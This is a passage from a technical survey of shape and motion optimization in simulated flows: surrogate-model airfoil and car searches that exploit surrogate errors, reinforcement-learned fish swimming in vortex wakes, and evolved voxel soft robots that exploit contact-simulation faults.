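For some problems, researchers now run the search in large-eddy simulation (LES) itself. *Far-Field Aeroacoustic Shape Optimization Using Large Eddy Simulation* (Hamedi and Vermeire, 2025) uses it to design quieter shapes. In *Shape optimization for trailing-edge noise reduction using large-eddy simulation and ensemble-based method* (2025), the quieter airfoil also had 5.6% less drag and 32.9% more lift, because the flow stayed attached for longer.

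*Aerodynamic Design and Experimental Characterization of an Airfoil at Low Reynolds Numbers* (2026) describes an airfoil optimized with unsteady RANS at a Reynolds number of 50,000. It had about 60% less drag than Drela's DAE-11 at the same lift, and the researchers validated their simulations against water-tunnel experiments. The DAE-11 was a weak baseline, since Drela designed it for a much larger wing at a Reynolds number roughly ten times as high.

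## Airfoils and cars optimized on learned flow models

Even one RANS simulation per candidate takes too long for many searches. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla et al., 2026) puts a flow simulation of a car at about 90 processor-hours, so a search that tries 10,000 cars would need 900,000. A surrogate, a fast learned model that imitates a slower simulation, needs about 0.02 processor-hours per car. To build one, engineers run the slow solver on many shapes and train a neural network to predict its output. They then measure the network's accuracy on similar shapes left out of the training.

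That test is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar shapes. Suppose real drag is $100+100x^2$ counts, where $x$ is a shape parameter, and every training shape has $x$ between 0.5 and 1. A model that learned the straight line $50+150x$ would be exact at both ends of this range and at most about 4% off in between. At $x=-1$, it would predict −100 counts, but the real drag is 200, as high as for the worst training shape. A search for the lowest predicted drag with $x$ between −1 and 1 would choose that design.

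Neural networks can fail in much the same way. *NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) explains that the outputs of many common types of network approach a straight line far from the training data.

### NeuralFoil and its confidence score

NeuralFoil imitates XFOIL, predicting lift, drag, pitching moment and the state of the boundary layer along the airfoil's surface. Its inputs are the angle of attack, the Reynolds number, 18 numbers that describe the airfoil's shape, a setting for how easily the boundary layer becomes turbulent, and any points where the designer forces that transition. The largest version has five hidden layers of 512 neurons. On a laptop it analyses 100,000 cases in 12 seconds, compared with 42 minutes for XFOIL, and its drag predictions differ from XFOIL's by 2.0% on average.

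Sharpe and Hansman built some physics into the model. It analyses each airfoil together with its mirror image and combines the results, so a symmetrical airfoil at zero angle of attack has exactly zero lift. It works with the logarithms of drag and Reynolds number, so predicted drag can never be negative. Using logarithms also turns a straight-line extrapolation into a power law, as boundary-layer theory suggests. The predictions are smooth, without the small dips in XFOIL's drag.

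For training data, they blended airfoils from a library of 2,174, altered the results at random and ran almost 8 million cases in XFOIL. It converged on a solution in 56% of them. They used the failures too, by training an extra output called "analysis confidence" to predict whether XFOIL would converge:

$$\text{confidence}=\sigma\!\left(\ell(\mathbf z)-(\mathbf z-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}(\mathbf z-\boldsymbol\mu)\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

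Here $\mathbf z$ is the list of 25 numbers that encodes the inputs, $\ell$ is the network's raw score, and $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the training inputs. The subtracted term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the average training case in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between inputs.

Over the training data, this squared distance averages 25, because each of the 25 inputs contributes 1 on average. A typical case therefore needs a raw score of at least 25 to get a confidence of 0.5 or more. With a raw score of 28, a case at a squared distance of 25 gets a confidence of $\sigma(3)=0.95$, while a case at a squared distance of 36 gets 0.0003. Far from the data, the raw score grows at most linearly with distance, but the subtracted term grows with the square of the distance, so confidence falls toward zero in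 every direction.

A search can use this score as a constraint, for example by looking for the lowest drag among shapes with a confidence above 0.90. The score predicts whether XFOIL will converge, but XFOIL can converge on a wrong answer, so Sharpe and Hansman overstate when they say the constraint guarantees results within the region where the surrogate is trustworthy. Adler and colleagues obtained XFOIL solutions for the thick airfoils they judged impractical at high Reynolds numbers, so requiring convergence would not have ruled those shapes out.

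Another safeguard is to use a surrogate that slightly overestimates drag where its predictions are uncertain. Sharpe and Hansman recommend this because it pushes the search back towards familiar designs. Similarly, at high speed NeuralFoil adds drag from shocks with a simple formula that typically overestimates it, which steers the search away from thick airfoils with strong shocks.

### The Daedalus airfoil again

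To test whether a search would exploit NeuralFoil's errors, Sharpe and Hansman used NeuralFoil to solve Drela's problem of minimizing the Daedalus airfoil's drag at six lift coefficients. The search took about 7 seconds. When analysed in XFOIL, the resulting airfoil performed similarly to one optimized with XFOIL itself and to Drela's DAE-11. Sharpe and Hansman concluded that NeuralFoil is "reasonably resistant to model error exploitation" on practical problems.

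This is good evidence that the search did not exploit differences between NeuralFoil and XFOIL. But XFOIL supplied NeuralFoil's training data, so the check cannot reveal errors that NeuralFoil learned from XFOIL. Sharpe and Hansman also compared NeuralFoil with wind-tunnel data, but for the NACA 0012 airfoil, not an optimized shape.

The problem was also fairly hard to exploit, because each shape was scored at six conditions and 18 smooth shape parameters leave less room for narrow bumps than the 40 Drela used in his first runs.

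### When the score covers one condition

ShapeBench shows how much the choice of problem matters. Its 103 design tasks fall into eight categories, including airfoils, wings, drones, whole aircraft and cars. Fazliani and colleagues used it to compare classical optimizers with newer ones in which a large language model proposes designs, receives their scores and pictures of the flow, and tries again. Their own optimizer, ShapeEvolve, also has a language model write short search programs.

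One airfoil task repeats the Daedalus problem. In another, the goal is the highest ratio of lift to drag at a single angle of attack and a Reynolds number of 10 million. When Fazliani and colleagues left out the constraints on the second task, the search found meaningless shapes with predicted ratios of 400 to 700 and a confidence close to zero. Very thin, highly curved airfoils had higher predicted ratios but lower confidence.

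They therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$\frac{C_L}{C_D}-500\sum_k v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the fraction by which a design violates constraint $k$. One constraint requires a confidence above 0.90, so a design that falls 10% short of it loses 50 points. Simply rejecting such designs would give the optimizer no indication of which way to move. A gradual penalty does.

With the penalty in place, they refined the best design from each of four optimizers in NeuralFoil and checked it in XFOIL. The ratio fell from about 360 to about 327.

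| Airfoils | Quantity | Difference between NeuralFoil and XFOIL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard NACA shapes | Drag | 0.37% on average |
| Random test cases, many of them stalled | Drag | 2.0% on average |
| Best designs for six lift coefficients | Weighted drag | At most 2.67% |
| Best designs for one condition | Lift-to-drag ratio | About 9% |
| Some other designs tried for one condition | Lift-to-drag ratio | Up to about 18% |

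The 9% gap suggests that the search favoured shapes whose performance NeuralFoil overestimates, although the lift-to-drag ratio combines the errors in lift and drag and so tends to have a larger error than either. The gap was the same for all four optimizers, but their refined airfoils were almost identical, so the four results count as one measurement. The predicted gain was inflated but probably real, since the weakest optimizer's best design had a predicted ratio of only 255 before refinement.

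The surrogate's errors also affected the constraint on pitching moment. NeuralFoil's predictions were off by 0.003 to 0.005 near the limit, so Fazliani and colleagues tightened it from −0.133 to −0.125 during refinement. Goinis and colleagues corrected the constraints on their blades in the same way.

### A car with hardly any drag

In the car task, the search can change 20 parameters of an estate car, constrained only by fixed limits on each. A surrogate trained on 1,200 simulations from the DrivAerStar dataset predicts the pressure and friction over the surface, and the program adds them up to get the drag. Its average error is 2.4%.

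Four very different optimizers all reached a drag coefficient of about 0.065, while most production cars have one between 0.2 and 0.35. The rear of the winning car droops so low that it has almost no ground clearance.

Part of this result comes from a scoring fault. The program calculates every car's drag coefficient with the same reference area, 2.37 square metres. The optimizers shrank the car to 80% of its original size, the smallest allowed, which reduces its frontal area to 64% of the original. The reported coefficient therefore falls by 36% even if the shape stays the same. The coefficient would be about 0.10 if it were calculated with the smaller car's own area, which is still far too low to believe.

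Limiting each parameter did not keep the car near the training data. In the design that Fazliani and colleagues examined most closely, 16 of the 20 parameters were within 5% of a limit. If the training cars' parameters were spread evenly and independently, a typical car would have two that close, and the chance of 16 would be less than one in a trillion. This design's squared Mahalanobis distance is 51, while on the same assumption the training cars would average 20, with a standard deviation of 4. The network takes the car's surface as input instead of these parameters, so the distance is only a rough guide, but a confidence term like NeuralFoil's would have flagged the design.

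Nobody has measured the drooping car's actual drag. DrivAerStar distributes only the results of its simulations, which were run under a restricted licence, so ShapeBench has no flow solver for this task. The claim that the optimizer exploited the learned model is therefore an inference, although a well-supported one.

Fazliani and colleagues also repeated the search with two sets of tighter limits, and even more parameters ended up at their limits. They take this as a sign that the surrogate has no believable optimum inside the permitted range. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a narrow enough range. More parameters would therefore reach their limits as the range shrank even if the model were accurate.

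### How the diagnosis works

ShapeBench's diagnostic program runs a fixed set of checks, then passes the results and pictures of the flow to a language model, which writes a report. The drooping car passed all six checks on whether the inputs and outputs were complete and within their limits. It triggered warnings on all three geometric checks:

| Geometric check | Warning level | Drooping car |
|---|---|---|
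| Share of parameters near a limit | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Sum of the changes in surface angles | 26° | 47° |
| Combined change in size, width and length | 2.4 | 2.402 |

The car also passed all four aerodynamic checks, but these are lenient. One accepts any drag coefficient from 0 to 1.5. Another confirms that total drag equals pressure drag plus friction drag, which is how the program calculated the total.

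The language model's report rated the risk of exploitation as high and the car's physical credibility as low, citing the geometric warnings, the missing ground clearance and the very low drag. It recommended a flow simulation and a minimum ground clearance. It also included an uncalibrated confidence score of 0.9. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had directed the search that produced the car.

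For an aircraft whose body blends into its wings, theory provides a stronger check. When Fazliani and colleagues minimized its total drag on a surrogate called BlendedNet, the optimizers chose a stubby shape with an aspect ratio of about 1.02 and a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004. Any wing that produces lift also has induced drag, the drag from pushing air down. For a flat wing its coefficient is at least

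$$C_{D,i}=\frac{C_L^2}{\pi\,AR}=\frac{0.206^2}{\pi\times1.02}\approx0.013$$

at the middle lift coefficient in the task. The surrogate's total is less than a third of this minimum, so the prediction must be wrong.

Requiring an aspect ratio of at least 2.5 did not solve the problem. The search moved to a different corner of the permitted range, and the predicted drag rose to between 0.006 and 0.007. The minimum induced drag at that aspect ratio is 0.0054, which leaves very little for friction and pressure drag.

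These errors also make it hard to rank optimizers. The average correlation between rankings on different ShapeBench tasks was 0.013, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Fazliani and colleagues conclude that an optimizer's success on one task is a poor predictor of its success on another. An optimizer also scores better if it exploits the surrogate more thoroughly, so a high rank is meaningful only if the winning designs perform well in a flow solver.

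### Keeping the search near the data

A moving vehicle complicates the confidence constraint because it passes through many flow conditions. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimized a small glider's wing together with its flight path, using NeuralFoil to calculate the air forces. They estimate that one such search needs about 10 million force calculations, which would take almost four months with a flow solver that needed one second for each.

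For each new wing, the program evaluates NeuralFoil at a fixed grid of angles of attack and Reynolds numbers, fits a polynomial to the results and uses it to find the best flight path. It then requires NeuralFoil's confidence score to be high enough at the grid points near that path. Requiring this at every grid point could reject a good wing because of conditions it never flies in, while checking only a few preselected points might miss some of the conditions along its path. Without any confidence constraint, the optimizer produced wing shapes for which NeuralFoil is unreliable.

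The constraint can't detect every error in the flight path. In one of its tasks, perching, the glider pitches up into a stall to land. Affinita and colleagues use a quasi-steady model, which leaves out the vortices that a quickly pitching wing can shed. NeuralFoil's confidence is the same whether the wing is pitching or steady, so the constraint doesn't detect this omission.

Designers can also confine the search to shapes that resemble the training examples. In *TripOptimizer*, Vatani, Elrefaie and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 8,000 simulated cars from the DrivAerNet++ dataset. The network's encoder compresses 50,000 points on a car's surface into a much shorter code. Another part rebuilds the car from the code, and a third predicts its drag. To improve a car, the program adjusts some of the encoder's weights until the drag predicted from the car's code matches the user's target,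 then rebuilds the shape from that code.

Because the network learned to rebuild only cars, it tends to produce shapes that still look like cars, a tendency called a generative shape prior. This makes a drooping rear less likely, but it does not correct the drag prediction, so a plausible car can still have more drag than the network predicts. Vatani and colleagues therefore ran independent flow simulations with more than 150 million cells. They report validated drag reductions of up to 11.8%, a far more modest result than the 0.065 car. Setting a target drag value probably also helps, because the search can stop at a believable improvement instead of continuing to the lowest drag the network will predict.

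## Fish trained in simulated Navier–Stokes flow

Vatani and colleagues ran flow simulations only to check finished cars, but with a large enough computer, researchers can run the whole search in a flow solver. Verma, Novati and Koumoutsakos (2018) did this in *Efficient collective swimming by harnessing vortices through deep reinforcement learning* to find out whether a fish can save energy by swimming behind another. Their simulated follower learned by trial and error to swim into the leader's vortices so that the vortices helped bend its body. With one-way coupling, the leader would have left no vortices.

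### Following the leader

*Learning to school in the presence of hydrodynamic interactions* (2015) had found that swimmers with fixed rules for reacting to their neighbours could not reliably stay in formation. They drifted apart or collided. Novati, Verma and colleagues (2016), in *Synchronised Swimming of Two Fish*, ran into a similar problem. They solved the Navier–Stokes equations in two dimensions around a pair of flexible bodies modelled on zebrafish. The Reynolds number, based on a speed of one body length per tail beat, was

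$$\mathrm{Re}=\frac{L^2}{T_p\,\nu}=5000,$$

where $L$ is the body length and $T_p$ the duration of a tail beat. In water, this fits a 5-centimetre fish that beats its tail twice a second.

At first, both fish used the same fixed tail beat. A follower that started 1.75 body lengths behind the leader gained 9.5% in top speed. Another that started 2.15 lengths behind and a quarter of a beat out of step lost up to 9.1% of its speed. In both cases the wake pushed the follower sideways until it left the wake within about six beats, so it had to steer to stay in.

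Novati and colleagues therefore let the follower adjust its body wave. The curvature at a distance $s$ from the head was

$$k(s,t)=A(s)\left[\sin2\pi\!\left(\frac{t}{T_p}-\frac{s}{L}\right)+M\!\left(\frac{t}{T_p}-\frac{s}{L}\right)\right].$$

The amplitude $A(s)$ increases from head to tail, and $M$ is a smooth bump that travels down the body with the wave. Every half beat, the follower chose whether the next bump would increase or reduce the bend, which let it turn and change speed. Its inputs were its position and heading relative to the leader, its current point in the tail beat, and its last two choices, but it could not sense the flow directly.

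The reward was $1-|\Delta y|/(0.5L)$, where $\Delta y$ is the sideways distance from the leader's path. A run ended with a penalty if the follower strayed more than half a body length sideways or left a zone one to three lengths behind the leader. After about 100,000 recorded steps of training, the follower used 29.3% less energy per unit distance than a solitary fish with a steady tail beat, although the reward did not include energy. Some of this saving may have come from a gentler stroke rather than from the wake, because the follower tended to reduce its tail movement.

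### Rewarding efficiency

In the 2018 study, the reward was the follower's swimming efficiency:

$$\eta=\frac{P_{\text{thrust}}}{P_{\text{thrust}}+\max(P_{\text{def}},0)}.$$

Here $P_{\text{thrust}}$ is the power of the water's forward push on the body, and $P_{\text{def}}$ is the power the fish spends bending its body against the water. The follower could leave the wake if swimming elsewhere was more efficient, but it stayed.

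The controller was a neural network with three layers of long short-term memory cells, which retain information from earlier steps. It estimated the future reward for each of five possible changes to the body wave, and the follower normally made the change with the highest estimate. *A review on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Mechanics* (2019) explains that the follower needed this memory because its past observations helped predict what would happen next. Its current position alone does not show which vortex will reach it next.

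The researchers' talk, *Harnessing Wake Vortices for Efficient Collective Swimming via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the results as changes relative to a solitary swimmer. The table adds the earlier follower for comparison.

| | Rewarded for position, 2D | Rewarded for efficiency, 2D | Hand-built controller, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming efficiency | +19.4% | +32% | +11.6% |
| Energy per unit distance | −29.3% | −36% | −5.3% |
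| Power spent on bending | −36.6% | −29% | – |
| Speed | – | +11% | – |

For the efficiency-rewarded follower, the solitary swimmer repeated exactly the same body movements in still water. Only the wake differed, so gentler strokes cannot explain the 32% gain. But some of the movements were responses to vortices and may waste energy in still water, so the 32% may overstate what a fish would gain by joining a leader. A better estimate of that gain would compare the follower with the most efficient solitary stroke the same training method could find.

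The efficiency formula can give a higher value even when the fish saves no energy. Novati and colleagues calculate thrust only from the parts of the body that the water pushes forward, so a stroke can score higher by increasing both the forward push on one part and the backward push on another. If thrust power rises from 2 to 3 units while bending power stays at 1, efficiency rises from 67% to 75%, though the fish uses the same energy. Energy per unit distance is a useful check because it was not part of the reward. It fell by 36% in two dimensions, so the follower did more than exploit the formula.

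Accounts of the follower's position differ. In the talk, it stays in line with the leader, but the published abstract reports an energy benefit at off-centre positions and none directly in line. Ulmer (2018), writing for the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, also describes the follower as offset from the leader's direction of travel. A fish's wake has two rows of vortices, so the follower may have stayed within the wake while keeping its head slightly to one side. This doesn't fully explain why the earlier follower saved energy when its reward favoured the centre line.

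### How a vortex helps to bend a fish

The follower moves its head in time with the sideways flow in the wake. It intercepts an oncoming vortex with its head and splits it, and the fragments travel along its body. As a fragment passes, it lifts the boundary layer off the skin. The lifted layer forms a vortex, which creates a secondary vortex next to the body. The water there moves fast and has low pressure, which pulls the body sideways.

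A vortex's suction does part of the muscles' work if the follower's body is already bending in the direction of the pull, but the muscles must work harder if the body is bending the other way. Whether the follower saves or wastes energy therefore depends on its timing.

A per-face drag rule cannot produce this saving. It ignores the leader, so the follower would use exactly as much energy as a solitary fish making the same movements. Adding the local water velocity $\mathbf{u}$ to Sims's rule shows what is missing. The power the water supplies to a face becomes

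$$P=-kA\,[(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u})\cdot\mathbf{n}]\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{n}).$$

Suppose a patch of the body moves sideways at 0.1 m/s. In still water, $P=-0.010\,kA$, and the fish must supply that energy. If the water moves in the same direction at 0.15 m/s, $P=+0.005\,kA$, and the patch gains energy from the water.

Even this extended rule would need $\mathbf{u}$ supplied at every point, and it would leave out how the follower's body breaks up the vortices it meets. Zhou, Seo and Mittal (2025), in *Hydrodynamically Beneficial School Configurations in Carangiform Swimmers*, make a similar compromise. They use the velocities in a leader's wake, taken from a full flow simulation, to predict which positions help a second fish, so they can compare many formations without a new flow simulation for each. Their model is based on a different benefit, in which the wake strengthens the vortex at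 the front edge of the follower's tail fin, and it would not reveal a benefit that works in some other way.

### From two dimensions to three

A two-dimensional wake is unrealistically tidy. Vorticity, written $\boldsymbol\omega$, measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. Away from the body, it changes according to

$$\frac{\partial\boldsymbol\omega}{\partial t}+\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla\boldsymbol\omega=\boldsymbol\omega\cdot\nabla\mathbf{u}+\nu\nabla^2\boldsymbol\omega.$$

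The first term on the right describes how the flow stretches and tilts a vortex, which helps break large vortices into small ones. In two dimensions this term is zero. The vortices can still merge or deform each other, but viscosity weakens them slowly. At a Reynolds number of 5,000, viscosity takes about 12 tail beats to spread out a vortex with a radius of a tenth of a body length. In Novati and colleagues' first simulations, the followers met the wake after about three or four beats, when its vortices would still have been strong.

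Verma and colleagues therefore tested the strategy in three dimensions, where the wake consists of vortex rings. The follower again intercepted the rings and lifted new ones from its own skin, and its efficiency rose by 11.6%. When they simulated two followers, each became about 11% more efficient. According to Ulmer, the researchers knew of no earlier three-dimensional flow simulation with more than one swimmer.

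This is good evidence that the mechanism isn't an artifact of two-dimensional flow, although the gain was only about a third as large. However, in three dimensions Verma and colleagues used a conventional feedback controller instead of the trained network. They chose a favourable position from the two-dimensional results, and the controller adjusted the follower's body wave to keep it there. The smaller gain could come from the weaker wake or from the simpler controller. Running the simpler controller in two dimensions would help to separate these explanations.

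Another group found a similar strategy with a different solver, a lattice Boltzmann method, which simulates fluid as populations of particles that move and collide on a grid. In *A numerical study of fish adaption behaviors in complex environments*, the trained swimmer held its position in a regular street of vortices and used them to save energy.

### Robots and living fish

Experiments also confirm that living fish can exploit vortices. Novati and colleagues cite studies in which trout slalomed through the vortices behind obstacles, with muscle activity and oxygen use both showing reduced effort. The studies don't establish how much effort a fish saves by swimming behind another fish, because a solid obstacle's wake slows the oncoming water, while a swimming fish leaves a wake with a backward jet.

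A robot's power use is easier to measure. In *Vortex phase matching as a strategy for schooling* (2020), Li, Nagy and colleagues studied pairs of robotic fish with soft tails, as well as living fish. The Max Planck Society reports more than 10,000 robot trials, with followers in many positions relative to the leader. The follower saved energy when it matched the timing of its tail beat to the vortices it met. This agrees with the simulations, in which timing was also important.

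The robots' savings also faded quickly with distance. They were clear about half a body length behind the leader, but turbulence dominated beyond about 0.7 lengths, and the interaction had almost vanished at one length. Novati and colleagues trained their follower at distances of one to three lengths. The two groups may measure distance between different points on the fish, and the robots' wakes may have been more turbulent than a wake at a Reynolds number of 5,000. Even so, the contrast suggests that two-dimensional simulations overstate how far behind a leader a follower can benefit from its wake.

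### Faults that remain in a full solver

No one seems to have documented an exploit by this follower, but its simulation had faults that a search could have used. One was the coarse training grid, with 2,048 cells per side compared with 8,192 in the final two-dimensional simulations. The mechanism depends on the boundary layer, which by the standard flat-plate formula is about 7% of a body length thick at the tail and thinner near the head. A coarse grid blurs this layer and can change when it separates from the skin. The finer simulations help check for this type of error, but not for errors that both grids share.

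Another weakness was that the muscles had no strength limit, because the program imposed the chosen body wave exactly, however hard the water pushed against it. The efficiency reward discouraged wasteful force. The follower could also change the wave only slightly, and only every half beat, so it couldn't adopt a rapid flutter like the one Maloney and colleagues' robotic fish learned in its simpler water model. With more freedom, it might have used brief, violent movements that real muscle could not produce.

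The energy calculation is mostly cautious. When the water bends the body in the direction it is already moving, $P_{\text{def}}$ becomes negative, and the formula counts it as zero. For example, a fish that uses 3 units of power for half a beat and receives 1 unit for the other half would average 1 if it could store energy, but the formula gives 1.5.

But zero may still be too low an estimate of the energy the fish uses when the water pushes its body to bend faster. The simulated body keeps to its prescribed curve at those moments, so its muscles must act as brakes, and real muscles use energy when they brake. A follower trained for efficiency will tend to favour those moments. If the simulation counted the energy used in braking, some of the saving might disappear, although no one has reported such a test.

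### The cost of moving water

The follower needed about 150,000 tail beats to learn. Verma and colleagues ran the simulations on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer, and reported the computing time in core-hours (one processor core running for one hour). For comparison, Michelis and colleagues' fitted drag model of a robotic fish runs 15 times faster than real time on a desktop computer. The table's first row assumes one tail beat per second, and the last column scales each computing time to the same amount of swimming.

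| Simulation | Grid cells | Ten tail beats | 150,000 tail beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted drag model | None | 0.7 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 2D flow, training | 2,048 × 2,048 | 36 core-hours | 540,000 core-hours |
| 2D flow, final | 8,192 × 8,192 | 96 core-hours | 1.4 million core-hours |
| 3D flow, final | 6,144 × 3,072 × 768 | 37,000 core-hours | 555 million core-hours |

If the drag model uses one core, the two-dimensional training simulation takes about 200,000 times as much computation, and the final three-dimensional one about 200 million times as much. The cells in the two-dimensional rows are the finest available. The program uses small cells only where the flow needs them, which helps explain why a grid with sixteen times as many possible cells takes less than three times as much computation.

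Verma and colleagues estimated that training on a coarser three-dimensional grid would take 1.2 million core-hours. This estimate seems to assume much less training than in two dimensions. If computing time falls in proportion to the number of cells and time steps, 1.2 million core-hours would cover only about 13,000 tail beats, less than a tenth of what the two-dimensional follower needed.

Because of these computational demands, researchers still use drag formulas even when they know what the formulas leave out. *Physics-informed reinforcement learning for motion control of a fish-like swimming robot* warns that simplified drag and lift formulas miss physics that can be especially important for small robots with weak motors. Such robots have the most to gain from using the wake, but they can't learn to do so in a drag model.

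### Shared solvers for learning

*Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (2026) introduces FluidGym, a collection of two- and three-dimensional control problems meant to make learning in simulated fluids easier to set up and compare. Its flow solver runs on graphics processors. Because the solver is differentiable, a controller can learn by gradient descent as well as by trial and error. Two standard reinforcement learning methods gave results that agreed with earlier findings, and a gradient method also worked well.

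*The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics* (2025) describes another collection, in which the usual goal is to reduce drag or steady a flow. The controller acts through jets, moving surfaces or temperature changes, and measures the flow at selected points. The developers match the timing of its actions to the flow's response time. This should also make it harder for a controller to exploit changes too fast for the solver to represent properly.

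Sharing test problems doesn't remove the computation each trial needs. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) tests a method in which AI coding agents develop control rules. It first uses BEACON, a set of seven one- and two-dimensional problems that need little computation, and then FluidGym. This shows whether the method still works when each trial needs a lot of computation, but not whether a particular rule exploited BEACON's simplifications, because FluidGym's problems are different.

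### Training for real water

Projects that end with a physical robot still often train in a simulation simpler than a full flow solver. In *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot*, Chivkula, Loya and colleagues (2026) built a fast simulation that approximates their robot's motion. A conventional feedback controller steers the robot along a path, and the program learns how strongly the controller should react to errors by calculating gradients back through the simulated swim. They report an excellent match when they used the learned policy on the physical robot.

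*Egocentric Station Holding of Robotic Fish in Unknown Turbulent Background Flow* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the robot must hold its position in changing currents without sensors that measure the flow. The researchers say accurate flow simulation takes too much computation for reinforcement learning, so they calibrated a faster simulation and transferred the controller from it to a flow tank without retraining.

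Full solvers are becoming more practical for this work. Maloney and colleagues say the controller in *Learning Agile Swimming* took hours of flow simulation to train. That paper's robot had several motors and measured the angle of each joint, whereas Maloney and colleagues' fish cannot measure the shape of its tail.

Maloney and colleagues also report that they accidentally set the robot's maximum tail-beat frequency to 6 Hz in their pool tests, although they had trained the controller with a limit of 4 Hz. This made every commanded frequency 1.5 times too high. Only 62% of the power in the robot's tail velocity was below 4 Hz, compared with 97% in simulation. Correcting for the wrong limit raises the figure to 77%, and they can't explain the remaining gap, although the timing of their measurements may make these figures too low. The main tail beat was 1.3 Hz, well within the range they had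 used to fit the water model. The robot reached targets almost directly behind it, which it had never practised in training, but it missed all four targets in a band to the side and rear because it could not turn tightly enough.

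## Soft robots evolved from voxels and springs

In the fish experiments above, the search could change only how a body moved. Other researchers have evolved whole soft bodies out of small cubes, called voxels, and a few have built the results from silicone or living tissue. A soft body can touch its surroundings in many places at once, so its score depends heavily on how the simulator models the floor or the water.

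### Cubes, beams and swelling muscles

Many of these projects use a physics engine called Voxelyze, described in Hiller and Lipson's *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (2012). The engine replaces each voxel with a point that has mass and can rotate, and joins neighbouring points with elastic beams. The beams resist bending, shearing and twisting as well as stretching, so the lattice keeps its shape better than one made of simple springs.

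For voxels of side $l$ and elastic modulus $E$ (the stiffness of the material), a beam resists stretching with a spring constant of $k=El$. Where two materials meet, the program uses a combined modulus of

$$E_c=\frac{2E_1E_2}{E_1+E_2}.$$

A beam between a soft voxel and one 100 times stiffer is therefore only about twice as stiff as a beam between two soft ones. A muscle is a voxel that swells and shrinks as the program changes the natural length of its beams in a regular cycle. This makes the voxel push or pull on its neighbours.

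The floor is also a spring. Hiller and Lipson gave it the same stiffness as the voxel touching it, because a harder floor would have required shorter time steps. They acknowledge that voxels can sink a long way into it. A column of ten 1-centimetre voxels as dense as water would sink 1 centimetre if its modulus were 0.001 MPa, but only 0.1 millimetres if it were 0.1 MPa, roughly that of soft silicone.

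Voxelyze uses Coulomb friction, in which a resting voxel stays put until the sideways force exceeds a fixed fraction of the force pressing it down. Once the voxel slides, friction equals a constant, usually smaller, fraction of that downward force. To detect collisions between parts of the same body, the program treats each voxel as a sphere, according to *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* (2019). Hiller and Lipson added these collisions to stop a body from passing through itself, not to support scientific conclusions about how soft bodies interact.

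They tested accuracy on bending beams. Simulated deflections were within 1.5% of standard calculations, and vibration frequencies were 4 to 10% above theory. (They describe the frequencies as slightly too low, but the figures in their table are too high.) They report no comparable test of the floor or of friction, which a crawling robot relies on to move.

### Robots that vibrated across the floor

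The vibrating robots of Cheney and colleagues moved by exploiting errors in simulated floor contact. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that smaller creatures would be more stable. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. With the long time step, the lowest cells could move into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out with a strong upward force, which added energy that the muscles had not produced, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

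Hiller and Lipson describe a different rule for the time step. It must satisfy

$$\Delta t<\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

for the stiffest beam and the lightest mass $m$ attached to it, and the number of voxels does not appear. Cheney and colleagues' version may have used another rule, or their smallest robots may have lacked the stiff materials that force a short step.

A single bouncing voxel shows how a long time step can create energy. If the floor is springy and undamped, and gravity is ignored during the bounce, the voxel should leave at the speed it arrived. With Hiller and Lipson's update rule and the longest step their formula allows, it does so to within about 0.3%. With a step 7.5 times longer, it leaves at 0.80 to 1.25 times its arrival speed, depending on its height at the last step before contact. The gains and losses nearly cancel over many random bounces, but a search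 can select a body whose rhythm makes it hit the floor at moments when it gains speed.

The free energy therefore comes from too long a time step, and it would fade as the step got shorter even if the floor stayed just as soft. The sinking comes from the soft contact model. A heavy robot would rest below the surface however short the step, and the floor would store energy and return it like a mattress. That is unrealistic for a hard floor, but it doesn't create energy.

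Making the step depend on the body worsened the problem, because the search could make its own test less accurate by shrinking the robot.

The researchers adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce sinking, which addressed the numerical fault directly. They also increased damping at the ground, which removes energy from the bounce whatever its source. Finally, they raised the minimum body size, which kept the search away from the longest time steps but did not make those steps more accurate.

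### Detailed bodies in simple water

Francesco Corucci, Cheney and colleagues later put Voxelyze robots in water, using the per-face drag rule described earlier. In *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments*, each robot's genes are two small networks. One determines from a voxel's position whether it is empty, passive or muscle, and the other sets the muscle's timing. Evolution favoured robots that travelled far with few muscles and little material. The researchers ran the evolution 15 times for each of five stiffnesses, from 0.001 to 10 MPa, on land and in water.

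On land, the softest robots collapsed and scored only by sprawling outwards. As stiffness increased, robots crawled, then bounced, and the two stiffest kinds walked upright. In water the order reversed, and softer robots travelled farther. Many swam with passive tentacles or flapping wings.

This advantage of softness may have little to do with softness itself. With no gravity and with drag that grows as the square of speed, stiffness matters only relative to how fast the muscles beat. A robot 10,000 times stiffer that beat 100 times as fast would follow the same path 100 times as fast. (Voxelyze's damping between voxels scales the same way.) Each test lasted a fixed number of beats, so the two robots would get the same score. Either something must have kept the stiff robots from beating fast enough, such as a limit on frequency, or their searches stopped short of the best design. Corucci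 and colleagues note that real stiff appendages often produce more thrust, the opposite of the trend in their simulations.

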